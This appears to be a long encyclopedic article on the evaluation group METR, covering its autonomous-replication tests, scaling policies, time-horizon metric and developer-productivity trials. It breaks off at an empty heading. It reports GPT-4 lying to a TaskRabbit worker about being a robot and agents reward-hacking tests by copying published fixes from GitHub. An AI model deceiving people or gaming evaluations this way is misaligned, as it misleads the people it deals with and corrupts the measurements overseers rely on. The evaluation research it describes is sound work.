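# METR: evaluating frontier AI models and measuring their time horizons

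## From ARC Evals to METR: origins, aims, people and funding

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the most advanced AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out tasks that take many steps. METR says it aims to find out whether the developers of such agents are on track to lose control of them, and it publishes its findings for governments, companies and the public. It expects that AI systems will eventually be able to do most of what people can do. It thinks some might then pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and that events could move too quickly for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. It therefore believes people outside the companies need to gather evidence early.

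METR began as ARC Evals, a team that Beth Barnes led inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research nonprofit. By 2023 the team had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models. The work METR is now best known for, measuring AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, came later.

### A model that copies itself

The team called that danger "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having this capability to the extent that it can do four things on its own: make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money into computing power; install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines and improve itself there; and recognise that a strategy is failing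 and try another.

The definition does not require a model to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful after somebody had leaked or stolen the weights.

They chose this capability because it makes every other risk harder to bound. A system that pays for its own computing could run for years in thousands or millions of copies, and the copies could fine-tune themselves or train successors. Testing one copy for an afternoon would therefore reveal little about what all the copies might do. Even crude crimes such as ransomware and blackmail would become serious at that scale.

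### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI let ARC test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the limits on ARC's access. ARC could try several early versions, but it could not fine-tune them (train them further for a purpose), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better.

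The team connected GPT-4 to a simple program through which it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, on a rented server with a little money and a language model account, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC tested parts of the problem separately: phishing a particular person, installing an open-source model on a new server, hiding traces and hiring people for small jobs. It found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI added that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, so the result was weak evidence about the released model.

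One exchange from these tests became famous. In a short excerpt in the technical report, GPT-4 asks a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asks whether he is talking to a robot, and the model replies that it has a vision impairment. News stories such as Joseph Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* covered the exchange. The team's own transcript, in METR's *The TaskRabbit example*, contradicts most of the account given in many retellings, in which the model hit an obstacle, thought of hiring a human and got past it.

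Hiring a person was the researchers' idea. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use the solving service 2Captcha, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out the model's typed commands by hand and sent back the contents of each page as text.

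Within those limits, GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker and sent him an email address and password. He soon reported that the account was ready, but logging in brought up another CAPTCHA. The model chose to delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher deleted that step and wrote in its place that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the chat, sent a screenshot, entered the worker's answer and got yet another puzzle. The worker then asked his question. Without anyone having suggested that it lie, the model wrote in its reasoning, which he could not see, that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

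He solved the second puzzle too. The model gave him five stars and a ten per cent tip, but by the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher then ended the run before GPT-4 had gained access to the account.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also correct the press version and stress that the model chose to lie. They call the episode proof of a "competency for social manipulation". A single exchange is weak evidence for that claim, especially since the worker was half joking and the model already had a false human name to use.

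### Twelve tasks, four agents

For its first public report, the team stopped helping models that got stuck. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and gave each one attempt at each of 12 tasks. Human overseers still intervened to simulate actions that would have affected outsiders, repair faults in the tools, and override refusals by replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan. The aim was to learn what the agents could do, regardless of whether they were willing to do it.

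The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to phishing a consenting student's university login and fine-tuning an open-source model on rented hardware. All of them were meant to be easier than ARA, so an agent that failed most of them was very unlikely to be capable of it. Passing them all would not prove that an agent was capable of ARA.

The agents completed nine of the 48 runs and partly completed three. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The best agent, which used the released GPT-4 and could delegate to copies of itself, completed four tasks, and the Claude agent completed two.

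The agents often made plausible plans but seldom recovered from setbacks. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as its target, produced an unconvincing login page and then got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web host's site. Agents invented names and email addresses when they could not find real ones. The Claude agent was supposed to make sure that its own controlling program always restarted, but it issued a command that would have killed the program if the program had been running on the same machine.

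Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from ARA and that casual users of the same models were highly unlikely to get close. They declined to extend this conclusion to the next generation of models or to the same models after fine-tuning. Their evidence on fine-tuning was that the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had tuned it for helpfulness and harmlessness, not autonomy. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on one run per task and the early version could also process much less text at once.

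### If-then commitments

A test like this is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what to do about a bad result. On 26 September 2023, in a post now known as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), ARC Evals proposed that developers should state which capabilities their current safeguards can handle and test their models for capabilities beyond those. If developers find such a capability, they must have the safeguard it requires in place or pause development until they do.

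One illustration was a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through building a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting that help before it could deploy the model, even internally. It would also need security good enough to keep the weights from thieves. Until it had that, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no further models of that kind. For a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the response might be to confine the model to extremely secure settings, to pause development, or both. A good policy would also specify who checks that the company keeps its word and how the company may change the policy.

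People who disagreed about the danger could accept the same rule, which was part of its appeal. Those who feared catastrophe would get a halt when dangerous capabilities appeared, and those who thought the fears premature could carry on until then. This works only if the tests are accurate, and ARC Evals conceded in the post that the science was very new and that tests might miss dangers or constantly raise false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented them as practice for regulation. A month later, it reworded the post after readers worried that the commitments would be taken as a substitute for regulation.

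The policies could also make matters worse if cautious companies paused and reckless ones did not. To address this, ARC Evals proposed an escape clause. A company that had exhausted other ways of reducing the risk from its rivals could continue scaling, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

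Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, now usually called frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December), twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

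All twelve policies described deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine defined capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, and these conditions gave the 2023 proposal its force. Only seven addressed elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Without it, a low score may understate what the model can do. The counts include any policy that addressed a topic, however weakly.

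A company can also change its own commitments. Anthropic, one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development, released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, until then, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it had dropped this pledge. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, including provisions for outside review.

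In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views, pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledged that readers could easily have got a different impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the honesty but concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Chris Painter, then METR's director of policy, had reviewed an early draft of the policy. He told TIME, as reported in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions as of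 July 2026, five of them from that year.

The objection is sound about the pause, but the hope that voluntary policies would help lead to laws has fared better. GovAI partly attributes California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to these frameworks. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still write its contents themselves.

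### Independence, a wider concern, and money

ARC Evals left its parent organisation in December 2023 and took the name METR. In April 2024, Emma Abele moved from president to executive director and Barnes became head of research, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its announcements. The list has no later notice about Barnes's position. Painter was president by September 2026, when he gave written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents.

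METR's main worry also changed. In 2023 it was a model operating uncontrolled on the internet, but METR has since focused increasingly on what models do inside the companies that build them. One reason is AI R&D acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI research and development. The 2023 post on scaling policies had already identified automated AI research as a capability that would require safeguards far beyond any then available. METR began hiring for tests of this ability in May 2024, and in January 2025 it argued that a model can be dangerous before its public release, a danger that a check at release would miss.

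By late 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, its three main lines of work were capabilities (including the automation of AI research), the monitoring of AI behaviour, and the risk that the industry as a whole loses control of its systems. The companies' policies had changed in a similar way, with six of the twelve covering automated AI research or AI self-improvement and only Magic's still listing autonomous replication and adaptation by name. Self-copying remains part of METR's work, though. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes an assessment of "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission and could start on a developer's own computers.

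Donations fund nearly all of METR's work. The first large sum came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In late 2025 METR told donors that each of its three lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

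METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept significant free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. It is therefore financially independent of the companies it assesses but still depends on their cooperation.

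## Measuring AI agents by the length of the tasks they complete

METR's twelve tasks from 2023 were enough to establish that agents were far from being able to copy themselves, but they didn't provide a scale for comparing models or show how agents' work compared with people's. In 2024 and 2025, METR built much larger sets of tasks and paid skilled people to attempt them too.

### Tasks timed on people

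RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, consists of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. Wijk and colleagues gave experts and AI agents equal time budgets. The agents worked faster, but the experts made better use of extra time. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

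HCAST, by David Rein and colleagues (2025), is broader, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its tasks take people from about a minute to about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. A one-minute task might be to look up a fact on Wikipedia, and an eight-hour task might be to optimize a program that tests trading strategies so it runs 30 times faster.

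Several smaller projects supported this work. METR ran a public bounty that paid outsiders for task ideas and finished tasks. It published the Task Standard, a common format that lets different organisations run the same tasks. In 2023 it built Vivaria, the software that ran its agents. In a separate study in early 2025, METR found that the best model, with some added tooling, could speed up GPU kernels (small programs that run on AI chips) by a factor of 1.8 on average.

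### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used these tasks to compare models released years apart on a single scale. The paper defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans take to complete tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing.

METR began by timing people as they worked on tasks. Its set of 170 tasks consisted of 97 from HCAST, all seven from RE-Bench and 66 new ones that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR needed the very short tasks because models from before 2023 could complete almost none of the longer ones. People made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that limits the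 influence of one very slow person. METR uses an estimate where it has no reliable timing.

METR then runs the agents on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, in which each agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The time an agent takes does not affect the measurement, though agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

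The third step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithms count doublings, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives 50%. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so twenty variants of a crossword puzzle cannot dominate the result.

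If a hypothetical model had a 50% horizon of four hours and b = 0.6, the formula would give it about a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and about 23% on a 16-hour task, which is two doublings longer. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio in real models. For 99% success, the hypothetical model would need tasks of little more than a minute. This helps explain why METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

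The 80% figures also depend heavily on the curve's shape. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately. METR (2026) has acknowledged that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because the whole curve flattens. Jonas Moss, a critic of METR's statistics, claims in the title of a forum post that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

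A model's chance of success can differ greatly between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on this chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

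### The trend from 2019 to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had grown almost exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, had reached about 50 minutes. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They also noted signs of faster growth from 2024.

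In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It had 228 tasks, and 31 of them took eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also replaced Vivaria with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute, but the switch made little difference to the results. The estimated doubling time since 2019 remained seven months, although METR had not remeasured the models from before 2023. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

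Part of that speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
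| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | January 2026 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | early 2026 |

By then the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) abandoned that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

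METR responded with a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at those requiring judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

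The interval excludes the original paper's seven-month doubling time, which confirms that growth has been faster than that paper found. But it includes both the 131-day and 89-day figures from January, so the result does not show that growth sped up again during 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, a working month, in less than ten months. They would reach that length in 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the original forecast.

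### Few long tasks, and estimated times

The data is weakest for long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them, using estimates for the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a reason to distrust such estimates. METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

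Timing more people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding fifty 32-hour tasks with two human attempts at each. The attempts would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

A model that succeeds at nearly everything also leaves little evidence about where its limit lies. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. This is why the interval is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also begin to matter. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

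These problems make the horizon of any one recent model uncertain, but they affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, treating human times as uncertain estimates where METR had treated them as exact. This widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

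If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every point on the chart moves up or down by the same distance, and the slope stays the same. A 2.3-fold error is about 1.2 doublings, so it shifts a forecast date by about eight months at the original pace and about four months at the latest pace.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. METR may have used more skilled people on harder tasks. If so, the measured times for long tasks are shorter than they would be with the same people throughout, and the true growth is faster than the published figure. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

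### Whose time is it?

The people METR times are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. However, they are new to each task, which slows them down. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own code to fix the same problems.

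METR accepts the point and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish it much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do an experienced employee's day of work, especially since METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs.

### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

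The method also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then allowed the relation between difficulty and human time to curve instead of assuming a straight line, as METR does.

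Overall, the time a task took humans predicted its difficulty for AI well, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. On all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used, their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a refined version of METR's method did.

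The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also computed an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart thus seems to track ability at software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nobody knows whether the relation stays roughly straight for tasks longer than those in the data, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that it may flatten or steepen again.

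*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) makes a more sweeping objection, that once METR has assumed a logistic curve, a regular doubling "pops out almost tautologically", since any new model that solves one more task will continue the line. This goes too far. METR fits each model's curve without using its release date, and as Nguyen and Fithian point out, nothing in the method forces the resulting horizons to grow exponentially over time. A reply to the post adds that many curves other than the logistic produce the same trend. The post's more convincing objection is that developers are trying to improve their models at the kind of task METR measures, which would make the trend a poor guide to other work.

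In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR applied the method to existing benchmarks in other domains. They found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly between domains. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. On questions about videos, the time humans need hardly predicted whether a model would succeed, and Kwa and Cheng doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there.

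In *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026), Nathan Witkin rejects the other benchmarks as independent support because many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. He is right that shared flaws make agreement between benchmarks weaker evidence. The large differences between their time horizons are harder to dismiss, and they are reason enough not to quote a software horizon as if it applied to AI in general.

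### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential growth

Forecasters have used the trend more boldly than METR has. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. They took METR's 80% horizon and assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. By 2027, AI agents would then be able to complete tasks that take people years.

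Forecasts of the time horizon depend heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings would take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite by then. With a steady four-month doubling time, the horizon would double ten times in 40 months, growing roughly a thousandfold.

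An infinite horizon is conceivable because, as Cotra points out, long projects are usually bundles of shorter ones. A team can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but it can split a month's work and almost always splits a year's. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep making progress on projects of any size by dividing the work. She doubts that this would fully work, because the planning is itself a long task and people benefit from understanding the whole project.

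Another argument is that the fixed 50% threshold requires models to succeed more often on long tasks than people do, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, measures models against human success rates instead and argues that METR's charts probably understate the rate of progress. Its author concedes that horizons calculated this way are very sensitive to the quality of the human data.

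The early evidence went against the steeper curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. After GPT-5 came out that summer with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the line in *AI 2027* put this horizon at four hours by the end of the year. No model METR had measured by mid-January 2026 came close. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon, about five hours, which by the usual ratio implies an 80% horizon of about one hour.

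Growth was nevertheless faster in 2026 than the old trend of doubling every seven months implied, and METR's data are not enough to determine what kind of curve it follows. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit the existing data equally well but produced very different forecasts.

The dispute is therefore about why growth sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for correct results). On this view, the faster pace may not extend to other work. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to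 a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly.

Growth of tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026. There was no sign of the predicted slowdown by then, but the interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months is wide enough that one could have begun undetected.

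## Whether benchmark results carry over to real work

METR's time horizons come from tasks with written instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. In early 2025, METR tested AI's usefulness more directly by timing programmers at their ordinary work with and without AI.

### Sixteen developers, 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use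 AI for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. They mainly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes requested by the project's reviewers.

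Earlier field studies had found that AI raised programmers' output by 14% to 51%. But they counted things like lines of code, which can go up simply because people write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided most of this problem by fixing each task before the coin toss. They then estimated the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

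In the trial, developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

AI slowed the developers down even though they were free not to use it. Their mistaken belief that it was saving them time helps explain this, since it gave them no reason to stop using the tools. That mistake is also a reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains from AI.

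### How far the slowdown generalises

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations, partly by reviewing 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the supported factors were specific to this setting, and the researchers warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere.

The setting was unusual because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and each developer had already contributed about 1,500 changes. Someone who knows exactly where a fix belongs gains little from a tool that has to find the place first. METR measures time horizons against newcomers, so a model with a one-hour horizon could still be of no help to the person who maintains the project.

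Lack of practice with Cursor is a weaker objection. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, and METR gave them just basic training, but 93% had used chatbots or similar tools and could have kept using those.

The study included only 16 developers, too few to represent programmers in general. But METR compared tasks with and without AI for the same developers, so differences in skill matter less than they would if separate groups had been compared. With 246 tasks, an effect of zero is unlikely, though the confidence interval comes close to zero.

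The trial's 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and does not describe current ones. One participant, who works on the LessWrong forum's code, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models had become much more capable since February 2025. The participant could accept that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier but found it much harder to believe that it still did.

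### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that this time the estimates suggested a speed-up. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considered the data only very weak evidence of how much the tools had improved.

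The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

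These choices removed the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on four-fifths of a developer's work and 50% on the rest, and the developer submits only tasks of the first kind. The experiment would measure a saving of 4%, but the saving across all the work would be about 13%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, though it could not say by how much.

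It had also become harder for some developers to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running or ran several agents at once.

METR responded by listing possible new designs for the experiment. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to do some tasks without AI. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the experiment, but would lose the realism of the original trial. METR could instead assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but the design would deter even more of those who refuse to work without AI and make a real effect harder to detect.

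METR also turned to evidence that doesn't require randomization. Its progress report for the same month, METR (2026), mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. In May it published a survey, described in METR (2026), that asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. METR called surveys "flawed but useful". Their main flaw is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, as the developers in METR's 2025 study had.

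### Code that passes its tests

The 2025 slowdown was puzzling because METR had measured a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers were using. In August 2025 METR (2025) tried to reconcile the two results by giving 18 of the trial's tasks to an agent running that model. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average.

METR first scored the agent's work by running tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions and that the agent had not seen. The agent passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, one per task, and concluded that the project could accept none of them without changes.

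Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, which these projects expect with any new code. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other faults, such as brittle or hard-to-read code. In one of the four, the reviewers found a fault in the core function that the tests had missed.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing solutions acceptable, and an average of 42 minutes across all 15. Both figures are well below the 1.3 hours the original work took. If these estimates are right, starting from the agent's code would probably have saved time, so they cannot explain the slowdown unless developers spent the time saved on writing instructions, waiting and reading the results. METR described the estimates as very rough. Its reviewers could also compare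 each solution with the finished human version, an advantage that a developer doing the job would not have had.

The sample was tiny, the projects were unusually strict, and METR used a basic agent and made little effort to get the best performance out of it. Still, the finding is relevant to any benchmark that relies on tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software problems on which the best models then scored 70% to 75%. METR thought it unlikely that agents could fully resolve 75% of such problems in practice. Its page about time horizons also cautions that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

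A lower score doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. The agent's documentation and tests were incomplete but often decent, and METR thought agents might be improving at writing them as fast as at writing working code, but from a lower starting point.

Reward hacking can also make a passing score misleading. In several runs in this study, the agent found the human developer's finished solution on GitHub, which hosts the projects. METR then checked all the other runs on the same tasks and found a few more cases. Looking up an existing fix is sensible in real work, but a test run in which the agent does this doesn't show whether it can write the fix itself.

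METR left these runs out of its analysis. How they are counted can change an agent's score considerably. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at one-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly and copies the answer in another ten. Its score is 50% if the copies count as successes, 44% if METR leaves them out and 40% if they count as failures. On METR's time-horizon curve, with a slope b of 0.6, a drop in the score from 50% to 40% would cut the agent's horizon from an hour to about 38 minutes.

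### Tasks that need judgement

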